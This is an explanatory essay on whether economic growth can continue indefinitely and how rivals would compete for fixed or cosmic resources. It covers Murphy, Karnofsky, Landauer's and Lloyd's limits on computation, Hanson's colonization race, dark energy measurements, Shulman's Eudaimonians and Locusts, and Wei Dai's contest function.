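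Murphy replies that efficiency also has limits. Electric motors already turn 80% to 90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps could become at most about three times more efficient. Murphy also argues that if half of the economy depends on physical resources, which have stopped growing, and the whole economy still grows by 2.3% a year, the physical share would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be so cheap that one person could buy all of it and raise the price. Murphy concludes that growth would have to stop well before then.

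The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, answered an earlier version of this argument with the example of air, which is essential and limited in supply but free. Nobody tries to buy it all, and anyone who did would drive up the price they had to pay.

Air is free only as long as there is more than people want, so the comparison is not quite right. Energy at a physical ceiling would be scarce, like land in a growing city, and its price would rise as people got richer. In models like Abbot and Malani's, energy keeps a constant share of spending, which they estimate at about 2%. If output grew tenfold on a fixed supply of energy, each unit would cost ten times as much, and nobody could buy up the supply cheaply. So Murphy's argument from prices does not show that growth must stop.

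Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* gives a better argument. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more atoms. Karnofsky answered in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* with deliberately generous assumptions. He assumed that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become 20 billion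 times better still.

Karnofsky does not call this a proof, since somebody might discover an experience of unimaginable value. But it puts the burden of proof on those who think growth can continue forever. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI might make it possible for the economy to double every year, but it could keep doing so for at most about 250 years.

Smith also expects growth to end, but because people will learn to alter their own desires until they are content with what they have. That would very quickly free their resources for what they value. But a locust would not choose to be content, and contented people might still need to defend themselves against one.

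### How much a computer can do with a joule

Hopes for endless growth on fixed energy often rest on computers, which could run simulated worlds that use far less energy than real ones. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure releases heat because a bit could be 0 or 1 beforehand but is always 0 afterwards. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same one, so the difference must pass into the surroundings as heat.

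Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At room temperature, all the sunlight striking Earth could power at most about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures a second. Suppose a computer now uses a million times the minimum. If its efficiency improved by 1.2% a year, it would reach the bound in about 1,160 years.

Part of this energy use is avoidable. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its working memory is blank again. Such a reversible computation has no minimum energy per step, although it generally has to run more slowly to waste less. But the copied answers pile up, and once the memory is full the computer must erase something to make room. Correcting errors also means erasing bits. Each erasure takes less energy at lower temperatures,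 which is why some writers have suggested waiting for the universe to cool.

Reversible computers still face the limits that Seth Lloyd described in 2000. A system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. A one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass could therefore perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Memory is also limited, because a given amount of energy in a given volume can take only a limited number of distinguishable arrangements. One kilogram in one litre can store at most about 10³¹ bits. To reach that maximum, the computer would have to resemble a small piece of the Big Bang, at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build one. A computer that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second today and improved by 2% a year would reach Lloyd's speed limit for one kilogram in about 4,200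 years.

Better computers affect competition differently from more land or sunlight. An owner who invents a more efficient program gets more from each joule without taking any joules from its neighbour. The neighbour can meanwhile spend its energy on music and perhaps copy the program later. This no longer holds if the owner researches weapons instead.

### Dividing a fixed supply

A race to claim the Sun's output would have a lasting effect on who owns what. Suppose two owners each start with half of the 19 terawatts the world uses today. One grows at 2.3% a year, and the other spends enough to slow its growth by a tenth of a percentage point. By the time they have claimed all the Sun's output, after about 1,350 years, the spender holds about a fifth of it. If spending slows its growth by a full percentage point, the spender holds only about a millionth, though that is still more than 20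 million times the world's current energy use.

Neither owner can then gain by building more collectors, because no sunlight is left to collect. As with the spring, an owner who uses today's supply for pleasure will have just as much tomorrow. The spender's loss therefore stops growing, as long as the other owner leaves the spender alone.

But the other owner may not. Murphy remarks that growth lets societies avoid arguing over how to divide the pie, and Karnofsky expects that argument to dominate once growth stops. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two owners who each have a share of a common pie. Every year, each must either enlarge the pie by a fixed amount or try to take part of the other's share. If both try to take, they block each other and nothing changes.

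Suppose that each of two owners can add 1 unit to the pie or take 1/64 of it. With equal shares, both prefer to add until the pie passes 31 units. At 32.5 units, their choices for the next year give them the following amounts.

| | B adds to the pie | B tries to take |
|---|---|---|
| A adds to the pie | A 17.25, B 17.25 | A 16.23, B 17.27 |
| A tries to take | A 17.27, B 16.23 | A 16.25, B 16.25 |

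Both owners are in the same kind of trap as the Parks and the Jungs, so they both try to take, and total resources stop growing forever.

In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, patience doesn't let owners escape the prisoner's dilemma, as it usually does when the game is repeated and each fears losing the other's future cooperation. Cooperation adds 2 units a year however large the pie is, but the slice worth taking grows with the pie. At 6,400 units, 1/64 of the pie is 100 units a year, and whoever takes it can keep it. Above some size, even very patient owners will therefore fight. Just below that size, both know that cooperation is about to end, so they have no future cooperation to protect and each does whatever benefits them immediately. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, and so on down to 31 units. If the owners are more patient, the reasoning starts from a larger pie but still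 leads down to 31 units.

In this model the smaller owner catches up with the larger one, contrary to the treadmill argument's prediction that a large owner will pull ahead. An owner with a small share gains little from a larger pie, so it starts taking sooner. If the pie starts at 10.5 units and the owners hold three quarters and one quarter, the smaller owner begins taking when the pie passes 15. The larger owner keeps adding to the pie alone until the two are level.

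Growth in this model stops because the owners fight, not because they run out of resources. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that if total resources have a maximum, such as a physical ceiling, the owners still start fighting at the same point, or at the maximum if they reach it first.

Other assumptions matter more. Cooperation could last if the pie grew by a large enough percentage each year instead of by a fixed amount, although no finite supply of energy allows such growth indefinitely. It could also last if taking became harder as the pie grew, for instance if the fraction an owner could take halved whenever the pie doubled. The basic model also assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If fighting destroyed enough of the pie, the threat of it could keep patient owners at peace.

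Delgado-Vega and Lee find some support for their model in advertising. Between 1914 and 1940, American cigarette advertising mostly encouraged more people to smoke, which helped every company. By the 1960s, companies were trying to take one another's customers. Fast-food chains made a similar change in the early 1980s, but a trade report from the time attributed it to the industry's slow growth. This suggests that slow growth led the chains to fight over customers, rather than the fighting slowing growth. That would be more worrying for owners at a physical ceiling, because the lack of growth could itself lead them to fight.

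The owners in this model consume their whole share of the total every year, even if conflict never ends, so endless conflict does not confirm the treadmill argument. Fighting uses only effort that could have gone into growth, and at a physical ceiling that effort has no other use. Two equal owners could fight forever and each still consume half the total every year.

Weapons need energy and materials, so how much owners can use for what they value depends on how much they have to set aside for defence. An owner with half of the Sun's output that used 90% of it on defence would still have about a trillion times the energy the world uses today. If its rival raised its own military share from 90% to 95%, the owner might have to do the same, which would halve the energy it had left for other uses.

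## Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonize the stars

Two owners who had divided the Sun's output could look for more energy at other stars instead of fighting over what they had. Hanson's working paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) works out how settlers would behave if they competed to reach those stars first. Settlers at the front of the race would have no resources left for anything else. His later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), keeps this grim picture of the frontier but allows for lively societies at the stars behind it.

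### What the model assumes

Hanson treats space as a desert with a few *oases*, places such as stars that hold concentrated resources. Settlers travel in *seeds*, craft that carry them to an oasis, where they build an economy and launch more seeds. Seeds can break down or hit dust on the way. *Mortality in flight* is the average number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the journey.

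An oasis belongs to whoever lands there first, because nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached. Colonists want different things, and colonies tend to pass on their goals to the colonies they start, which continues for many generations.

The model also assumes that no authority can control the frontier. According to the 2008 chapter, this becomes true once the economy around the Sun stops growing quickly. Until then, that economy can send richer and more advanced fleets to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Afterward, it loses that advantage, and colonists with a long enough lead are out of reach because nothing travels faster than light.

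### The condition at the leading edge

Suppose each colony builds for *s* years and then launches seeds that fly a distance *x* at speed *v*. The colonists also choose *h*, the seeds' hardness, meaning how well they withstand collisions. Those at the leading edge choose all four to make their speed of advance

x / (s + x/v)

as high as possible, while keeping

R(s) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)] ≥ 1

Here R(s) is the resources a colony has available for seeds after *s* years, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is mortality in flight. The second expression is the number of seeds that survive, so the condition requires each colony to leave at least one successor.

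The numbers in this example are invented. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and nine out of ten die over every 10 light-years they travel. A colony can launch 10 seeds after 50 years, 10,000 after 100 years, or 100,000 after 150 years.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years from landing to landing | Speed of advance, as a share of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
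| 50 | 10 | 10 light-years | 70 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 180 | 22.2% |
| 150 | 100,000 | 50 light-years | 250 | 20.0% |

Waiting 100 years is best, because colonies that leave earlier have too few seeds to go far, and those that stay longer gain too little for the extra time. Hanson shows that if mortality per light-year is constant, leading-edge colonists don't launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. By the same reasoning, people who wanted their descendants to keep up with the leading edge would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economy slowed down.

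Hardness is extremely valuable. If better shielding let one seed in ten survive 20 light-years instead of 10, then on a 40-light-year flight 100 seeds would yield as many survivors, on average, as 10,000 with the old shielding. The colony would gain from the better shielding as long as each seed took less than 100 times as many resources to build.

The winners leave only one successor each, on average, because faster lineages outrun any that leave more. Suppose one lineage flies 37 light-years at a time instead of 40. Two of its 10,000 seeds survive, so it doubles in number every generation, but it advances at only 21.3% of light speed. After 10,000 years it is nearly 100 light-years behind the leaders and keeps arriving at stars that already have owners. If colonies at the front could regularly leave two successors, some would fly a little farther or launch a little sooner and become the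 new front. The front speeds up in this way until each colony leaves exactly one successor on average, and going any faster would mean dying out.

Spending resources on anything other than colonization slows expansion, as flying too short a distance does. A colony that used half its resources on music and gardens would have 5,000 seeds left and would have to limit their flights to 37 light-years for one to survive. Its descendants would reach the far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across about 20,000 years after the leaders. Colonies at the leading edge therefore have no slack, as the treadmill argument predicts.

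*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) reached a similar result with a different method. It borrowed a theory of how parasites exploit their hosts to simulate civilizations that differed in how sustainably they used their home planets. The more sustainable ones spread to other stars much more slowly, if at all.

### Falling behind

Some seeds land late or in the wrong place, so most lineages eventually fall behind the front. Hanson finds that these colonists value a landing only by how far behind the front it is at the time. In the example, they would value a landing at the front today as much as one at the front 10,000 years from now, about 2,200 light-years farther out. Hanson calls this "infinite patience" towards investments whose returns keep up with the front.

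In Becker's economy, the most patient household eventually consumed most of its income because it had no better use for it. Hanson's colonists are even more patient, but they never reach that point because there is always another unclaimed star ahead of them.

Colonists are also in a great hurry to leave wherever they are. They value later returns at the same star less, because the wave has moved on by then. If their resources there grow more slowly than some rate, they would rather launch everything they have. Those who arrive late find the best oases occupied, so they settle for worse ones and stay longer to produce more seeds. They then send those seeds more slowly over shorter distances, which puts them further behind. The 2008 chapter describes colonists far from the front as increasingly desperate. They would give up a moderate speed for a gamble between a much higher speed and a much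 lower one.

If everyone behaved like this, the region behind the front would be nearly empty. Colonists would have used up the easily used resources and abandoned most colonies, but anything that yields its energy slowly would remain. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing.

Hanson suggested that such a wave could have passed our solar system long ago without our noticing. One survey of 230 stars like the Sun found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. We would expect this result if collecting starlight took too long to interest the colonists, but also if there had never been any colonists. The wave should have left mines, wreckage and a shortage of quickly usable resources, and its front should still be visible in the distance.

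Colonists who abandon a star leave most of its energy for anyone willing to use it slowly. They have neither saved its resources for later nor enjoyed them, so the star fits neither side of the argument about spending. Hanson admitted that slower colonists with different aims might follow the first wave, and thought leaving them out was perhaps the paper's most serious omission. A wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered about half as much volume at any given time. Colonists who valued other things more than speed could therefore own a great deal, provided the leaders had left enough for them to start with.

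### The settlers who stay behind

In the 2008 chapter, the later inhabitants can come from the leading wave itself. A colony that launches its seeds may leave a few settlers behind, perhaps with equipment that cannot be moved, such as the launchers. If these settlers give up the race, they can develop their star and then settle empty stars nearby.

Selection works only weakly against leaving settlers behind. Suppose colonists in the invented example leave 1% of their resources at every star. With 9,900 seeds instead of 10,000, each flight is shorter by less than a twentieth of a light-year. They cross the galaxy in a little over 450,000 years, about 270 years behind rivals who left nothing. If they left settlers at only one star in twenty, they would lose about 14 years. Luck could matter about as much as the 270-year delay. If each generation randomly ran five years early or late, a lineage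 would typically end up a couple of hundred years off schedule.

Those settlers could then keep what they had. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would need for a good chance of success, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. A neighbour with more descendants therefore cannot simply take over a star, just as private ownership kept such a neighbour from taking over a plot of land in Malthus's valley. The settlers could use most of what the star produced for whatever they liked.

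The settlers' preferences would be largely an accident. According to Hanson, the mix of societies in the interior depends on how common each type of colonist was at the frontier and how often that type left people behind. Suppose that 90% of frontier colonists leave settlers at one star in 1,000, and the other 10% leave them at one star in 20. The smaller group would found about 85% of the settlements, even though leaving settlers had hardly helped it in the race. Selection among the settlers might eventually favour some ways of life over others, but Hanson does not model this.

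The interior matters more than the frontier because it has far more stars. In a settled disc of stars 10,000 light-years in radius, only 2% of the stars would be within 100 light-years of the edge. The 1998 paper and the 2008 chapter agree about what life would be like at the edge but disagree about the interior.

Settlements might also die out. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Frank 2019) models a galaxy in which settlements last for a limited time and others may later resettle the same places. For some settlement lifetimes and rates of spread, the galaxy reaches a steady state in which only some of the suitable planets are inhabited. The region behind the front would then contain a mix of inhabited and empty stars.

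Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that the scenario's assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. Even if they do, up to 95% of our descendants could be living in some other way.

### Short hops or long ones

The frontier becomes harsh only if selection has many generations to work. In the example, crossing the galaxy takes 2,500 generations. A lineage that left 1% more successors than its rivals in each generation would gain only 3% on them after three generations, but over the whole crossing it would grow about 60-billion-fold relative to them.

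Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that nearly every star within range might have an owner after two or three generations of probes. The space between galaxies is so empty that a longer flight takes more time but adds little danger. They estimate that 40 probes travelling at 99% of light speed would be enough for one to reach even the most distant galaxy within range. That probe could then build a large energy supply and launch probes at every star in the galaxy almost simultaneously.

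Whether colonists make short hops therefore depends on mortality. If nine in ten seeds were lost every 10 light-years (an invented figure), a direct flight of 1,000 light-years would require 10¹⁰⁰ seeds, more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Ten seeds would be enough to cross the whole galaxy if nine in ten were lost over its full width.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that dust tends to create a threshold distance. A colony needs few spare probes up to that distance, but disproportionately many beyond it. The threshold depends on the probe's design and the amount of dust. Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so colonists might need a few stops on the way out, though still far fewer than 2,500.

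Hanson's equations also work only if the danger per light-year increases during a flight, for instance because seeds wear out. If the danger stayed constant, colonists behind the front would always do better to fly past crowded stars than to land among competitors, so nobody would ever land.

Even with fewer generations, someone who wanted stars for a later purpose would still have to reach them first, and might use up a lot of energy doing so. But with only two or three generations, the winners could still have much the same goals as the people who sent them, and might then spend what they had won, as Christiano expected. Hanson does not estimate how much of the universe's resources a race would waste, a question Carl Shulman later took up.

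### Colonists who want different things

Animals evolve to spread faster at a frontier. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) describes an experiment in which bean beetles spread through identical artificial landscapes. In some of the invasions, the researchers prevented the beetles that travelled farthest from accumulating at the front. After ten generations, the invasions left to evolve had spread 8.9% farther than the others, and the distances they covered varied 41 times as much. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* reports that wild toads also came to travel faster as they invaded new territory.

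Another experiment, *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, suggests that this does not require new mutations. After eight generations, populations at the edge travelled more readily than those in the core, probably because selection had acted on differences already present at the start. A civilization that copied its goals perfectly could therefore still face selection if its first colonists disagreed with one another. But the edge populations also reproduced more slowly, perhaps because travelling used energy they needed for offspring. In Hanson's model, colonists likewise accept fewer successors in exchange for speed.

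The pressure to spread seems to ease once the front of an expanding population has passed. *After the games are over* links trade-offs with other traits to a later decline in animals' tendency to spread. This somewhat supports Hanson's idea that people at long-settled stars would live differently from those at the frontier, although beetles, unlike colonists, cannot decide to leave settlers behind.

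If every seed carried an exact copy of the same goals, as machines might, and all of them wanted to expand slowly, there would be no differences for selection to act on. Hanson accepts this but thinks that keeping colonists alike would require a strong central government for as long as the race might last. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that advanced civilizations may not want to expand, because interstellar travel will never be cheap and nobody should assume life always fills every available space. But Hanson's model needs only a few ambitious colonists whom nobody stops, even if most people don't want to expand.

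In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects governments to try to stop interstellar colonization. A world government that had controlled population growth and economic competition could lose that control if distant colonies ignored its rules, so it might ban travel to other stars. The ban would have to stop every group, because one that escaped and kept expanding could undo it.

### Pooling the resources of several stars

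Hanson assumes that owning neighbouring stars brings no special advantage. Someone who owns ten stars can launch no better seeds than ten owners with one star each, so colonies have little reason to combine.

Sandberg gives an example in which pooling energy from several stars decides the race. Two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other has so few resources that it can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and pools their energy for one fast launch, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering energy.

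The richer group loses only because it makes a mistake. It could have claimed the nearby stars first and then launched from them. If both groups plan well, the one that starts with more resources wins. With economies of scale, the frontier might therefore belong to a few large alliances rather than many independent colonies.

The 2008 chapter suggests that even without such economies, colonists might cooperate within long "threads" stretching back from the front, so that their seeds would not compete for the same stars. Threads whose members cooperated well would slowly take over more of the frontier. Cooperation would save resources within each thread, but the threads would spend those savings on racing each other.

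There may also be economies of scale in using the resources won in the race. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai points out that a black hole's usefulness for getting rid of waste heat grows faster than its mass, so one large black hole could be more useful than many small ones with the same total mass. Settlers in the interior would then have a reason to merge their holdings or take over their neighbours', and being able to defend holdings with few resources would matter more than in Hanson's version.

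Dai had raised a related possibility soon after Hanson began circulating the idea. If whole regions coordinated, they might need to race only at their borders and could leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied on the same mailing list, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to build a model to find out.

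## What happens when every reachable galaxy has been claimed

Hanson's colonists never stop racing, because there is always another unclaimed star ahead of them. In our universe they would probably run out of stars to claim, because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Once the last reachable galaxy had been claimed, nobody would gain by hurrying. In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, used this to argue that colonists who want to enjoy their resources can race as fast as those who want only to expand, and start spending when the race is over. How much they would have left depends on how many resources the race uses up.

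### Why the frontier is finite

Galaxies are moving apart because the space between them is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Gravity holds each group together, so the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will stay within reach while everything else drifts away.

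On a map that shows every galaxy where it is today, a ray of light that leaves now crosses less distance each year, because space keeps stretching and each light-year the ray travels covers a smaller part of it. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the ray would cross 8.7 billion light-years of the map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on, never getting further than about 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's exact figure is 16.5 billion, because space is expanding somewhat faster today than it will in the long run.

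The galaxies within that distance make up the reachable universe. There are about 20 billion of them, less than 5% of those we can see. A civilization whose ships averaged a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of those 20 billion.

Ord calculates that for each year a civilization delays setting out, it loses the chance to reach about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe.

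| Delay | Share of galaxies lost | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | Nearly all | 55, the Local Group |

A civilization with no rivals has little reason to hurry. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster, or the expedition more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion.

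When rivals want the same galaxy, a ship that arrives second may get nothing. Rivals might still wait for better engines, because Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion makes up for starting a year later. But waiting favours the side with more resources, so a weaker side may do better to leave early and in secret.

### If dark energy is fading

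The number of reachable galaxies is limited only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, and they use w for the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is always −1. Ord explains that the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite if w had any constant value between −1 and −1/3. If w were above −1/3, the expansion would no longer accelerate, and a ship could eventually pass any number of galaxies. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear even atoms apart.

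In March 2025 the team running DESI, an instrument in Arizona that is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. Physicists measure the strength of such evidence in sigma, and usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. DESI's data alone gave only 1.7 sigma, according to *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), but adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raised this to 3.1. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) reports 2.8 to 4.2 sigma when data on exploding stars is included as well, depending on which set of stars is used.

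The evidence has since weakened a little. After astronomers recalibrated the set of stars behind the highest figure, *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma across several data sets and models. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) combined observations of 2,884 exploding stars with the other data and found 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method. Experts remain divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans, who is convinced by DESI's result, and the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is confident the team has misinterpreted it.

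These measurements concern the past, but the size of the frontier depends on what dark energy does over the next hundred billion years. Tucker's best fit is

w = −0.861 − 0.60 (1 − a)

where a is the distance between galaxies relative to today. If the formula held in the future, w would pass −1/3 when distances were about 1.9 times what they are now, a little over ten billion years from now, and the frontier would have no end. That is a lot to ask of a formula fitted to the past. In the version of it that best fitted DESI's results, w rises to large positive values, which *ΛCDM* (2025) calls surprising behaviour.

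Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted a physical model of dark energy instead. The fit gave a 93.8% preference for a future in which the energy of empty space becomes negative, after which the universe might collapse. If it did, colonists would have to finish both competing for resources and spending them before the collapse.

### Neighbours who close the frontier sooner

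Even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating, a civilization would eventually run into others. Ord observes that this happens in a large enough universe however rare civilizations are, as long as the chance of one arising is not zero. Each would then end up with a finite territory.

Hanson and three co-authors coined the term "grabby aliens" for civilizations that expand fast and visibly change whatever they take. They argued in 2021 that such aliens could explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. No new civilization can arise in a region that grabby aliens have filled, so a species like ours has to appear before they arrive. Joe Carlsmith prefers a simpler explanation for why we see no aliens, that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. If so, there may be no other civilization within reach.

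If there is another civilization, it could limit our expansion from very far away. A civilization setting out today from up to 33 billion light-years away could reach some of the same galaxies as we could. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilization would mean that it will limit our own expansion to some extent. We would see it as it was long ago, and it would have kept growing since. If it was expanding at half the speed of light, its edge would already be halfway to Earth when we first saw it.

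If neighbours surrounded us at a distance of 2 billion light-years and everyone set out now at close to light speed, the borders would form about a billion light-years away, leaving us roughly 4 million galaxies instead of 20 billion. If we delayed by a million years, we would lose about 0.15% of our territory, roughly eight times the share in Ord's table. But expansion would end much sooner, and everyone could then stop racing for territory.

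### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time. The *Eudaimonians* want to turn star systems into homes for people who lead rich, happy lives. The *Locusts* want only to expand as fast as possible, so they spend all their resources on expansion. Shulman argued that the two are still almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy.

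The Locusts and the Eudaimonians would both send probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an artificial intelligence, star charts and a civilization's technical knowledge, which might take up many exabytes. The Eudaimonians' instructions to start creating happy lives after the race might add a billionth to this data. Their probes could also carry a simple instruction to obey later orders. Since the engines, factories and shielding might weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days.

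In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually matter, because the Locusts would get ahead, surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them. But only a finite number of galaxies can be reached in our universe, so the race ends before the penalty can compound. Shulman also expected error correction to keep the probes' goals intact along the way.

Suppose the two home stars are 10 light-years apart, both civilizations travel at close to light speed, and luck plays no part. The Eudaimonians are up to 10 light-years closer to the galaxies on their own side, which gives them a head start of up to about 10 years. They reach a galaxy first if the penalty delays them by less than their head start for that galaxy.

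| Speed penalty | Time lost by the edge of the reachable universe | Eudaimonians' share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| One part in a trillion | 6 days | 49.9% |
| One part in 10 billion | 1.65 years | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 16.5 years | 3% |
| One part in 100 million | 165 years | 0.003% |

The result is very sensitive to the size of the penalty. A penalty of a trillionth is harmless, but one of a billionth causes the loss of nearly everything.

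Random delays make the Eudaimonians' position safer. As Shulman noted, meteorites, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would delay some probes more than others. If each side's arrival times typically varied by a century, the Eudaimonians would still be first at about 45% of the most distant galaxies even if they arrived 16.5 years later on average. This variation would not make up for a large delay, though. A civilization that travelled 1% slower because it enjoyed itself on the way would reach those galaxies more than 160 million years late.

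If dark energy faded so that new galaxies could be reached forever, a penalty of a trillionth would confine the Eudaimonians to a region about 10 trillion light-years across. Their share of the galaxies would shrink towards zero, as in the treadmill argument, but they would still own almost 30 million times as many galaxies as the reachable universe holds today. Ord warns, however, that most matter may decay before anyone could reach it.

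### Objections from Shulman's readers

Hanson replied that the plan works for people who control a large part of the frontier from the start, but that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it should be easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human.

Another reader doubted that anyone would include the instructions, because creating happy strangers billions of years from now wouldn't benefit the builders, and probes that only reproduce would be simpler to build. Shulman thought politics would favour the Eudaimonians. Launching the first probes would take a huge effort, and few people would support a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. They might support probes that were expected to provide protection from aliens, scientific information or something else of value.

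The same reader worried that if every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving to death, the suffering during the race might outweigh the happiness that followed. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, whereas the Eudaimonians could later devote whole star systems to happy lives. The reader admitted to having been somewhat too pessimistic, but only on the assumption that the winners would really use their resources to create happy beings.

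That assumption does not follow from Shulman's argument. By his reasoning, wanting something besides growth is hardly a handicap, whatever that something is. Someone else asked who would win if the Eudaimonians raced against people who wanted to turn all matter into whatever feels the most pleasure. That race would be close to a tie, and so would one against sadists.

The argument also works only if the winners can keep what they claim, which depends on how hard it is to defend a galaxy, and if the race leaves something worth having. Colonists might take whole star systems apart to build enormous rockets with a tiny chance of reaching the frontier. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do such things early on, when burning one star could win them many others. But they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached, and could start burning fewer well before then.

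### What speed costs

Kinetic energy rises without limit as a ship approaches the speed of light. A ship of mass m needs

E = (γ − 1) mc²  with  γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed, c is the speed of light, and mc² is the ship's rest energy, which is what it would release if all its mass turned into energy.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, in units of rest energy | Time behind light after a billion light-years |
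|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10 million years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1 million years |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100,000 years |

Near light speed, adding another nine to the speed, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed, takes a little over three times as much energy and removes nine tenths of the remaining delay behind light. A racer with a rival close behind might always want to go faster.

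These energies are enormous for a ship but small compared with a star's output. Suppose that a probe carries 500 tonnes, the heaviest payload that Sandberg mentions, at 0.999 of light speed. If it stops using a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, the probe and its fuel would weigh about 45 times as much as the payload at launch. Launching it would use about a ninth of a second of the Sun's output, and launching one to every reachable galaxy would use about 70 years of that output.

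Worse rockets would greatly increase the energy needed. A probe that braked from 0.99 of light speed with a fusion rocket would have to weigh about 4.5 billion times as much as its payload. Launching 20 billion of these would take about 2 billion years of the Sun's output. But a galaxy of 100 billion Suns gives off that much energy in about a week.

Using more energy to gain speed also stops being useful at some point. At 94% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars would deliver about 150 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a ship, and a grain of dust could destroy the ship. Sandberg concludes that the energy used for speed would be very small compared with the resources within reach. This fits Armstrong and Sandberg's earlier plan, in which a small fraction of one solar system is enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy.

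Sandberg allows for two exceptions. On a very dangerous route, colonists might need huge numbers of spare probes. And when both sides have reached the highest possible speed, each can still raise its chance of arriving first by sending more probes. Rivals could spend any amount on these extra probes.

### Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy

Wei Dai used a simple game to show how much such rivals might burn. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns x and B burns y, A ends up with

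(0.5 − x) + x / (x + y)

The last term is a *contest function*, a formula that gives each rival's share of a prize from what each spends to win it.

If neither burned anything and they split the second galaxy equally, each would have a whole galaxy's worth. But then either could take nearly all of the second galaxy by burning a little, so both burn more until any further burning would use up at least as much as it wins. That happens when each burns 0.25, half of its original holding. They still split the second galaxy equally, but each ends up with only 0.75. Neither can do better by changing only the amount it burns. If B still burned 0.25, A would end up with 0.725 by burning 0.15, or 0.733 by burning 0.35.

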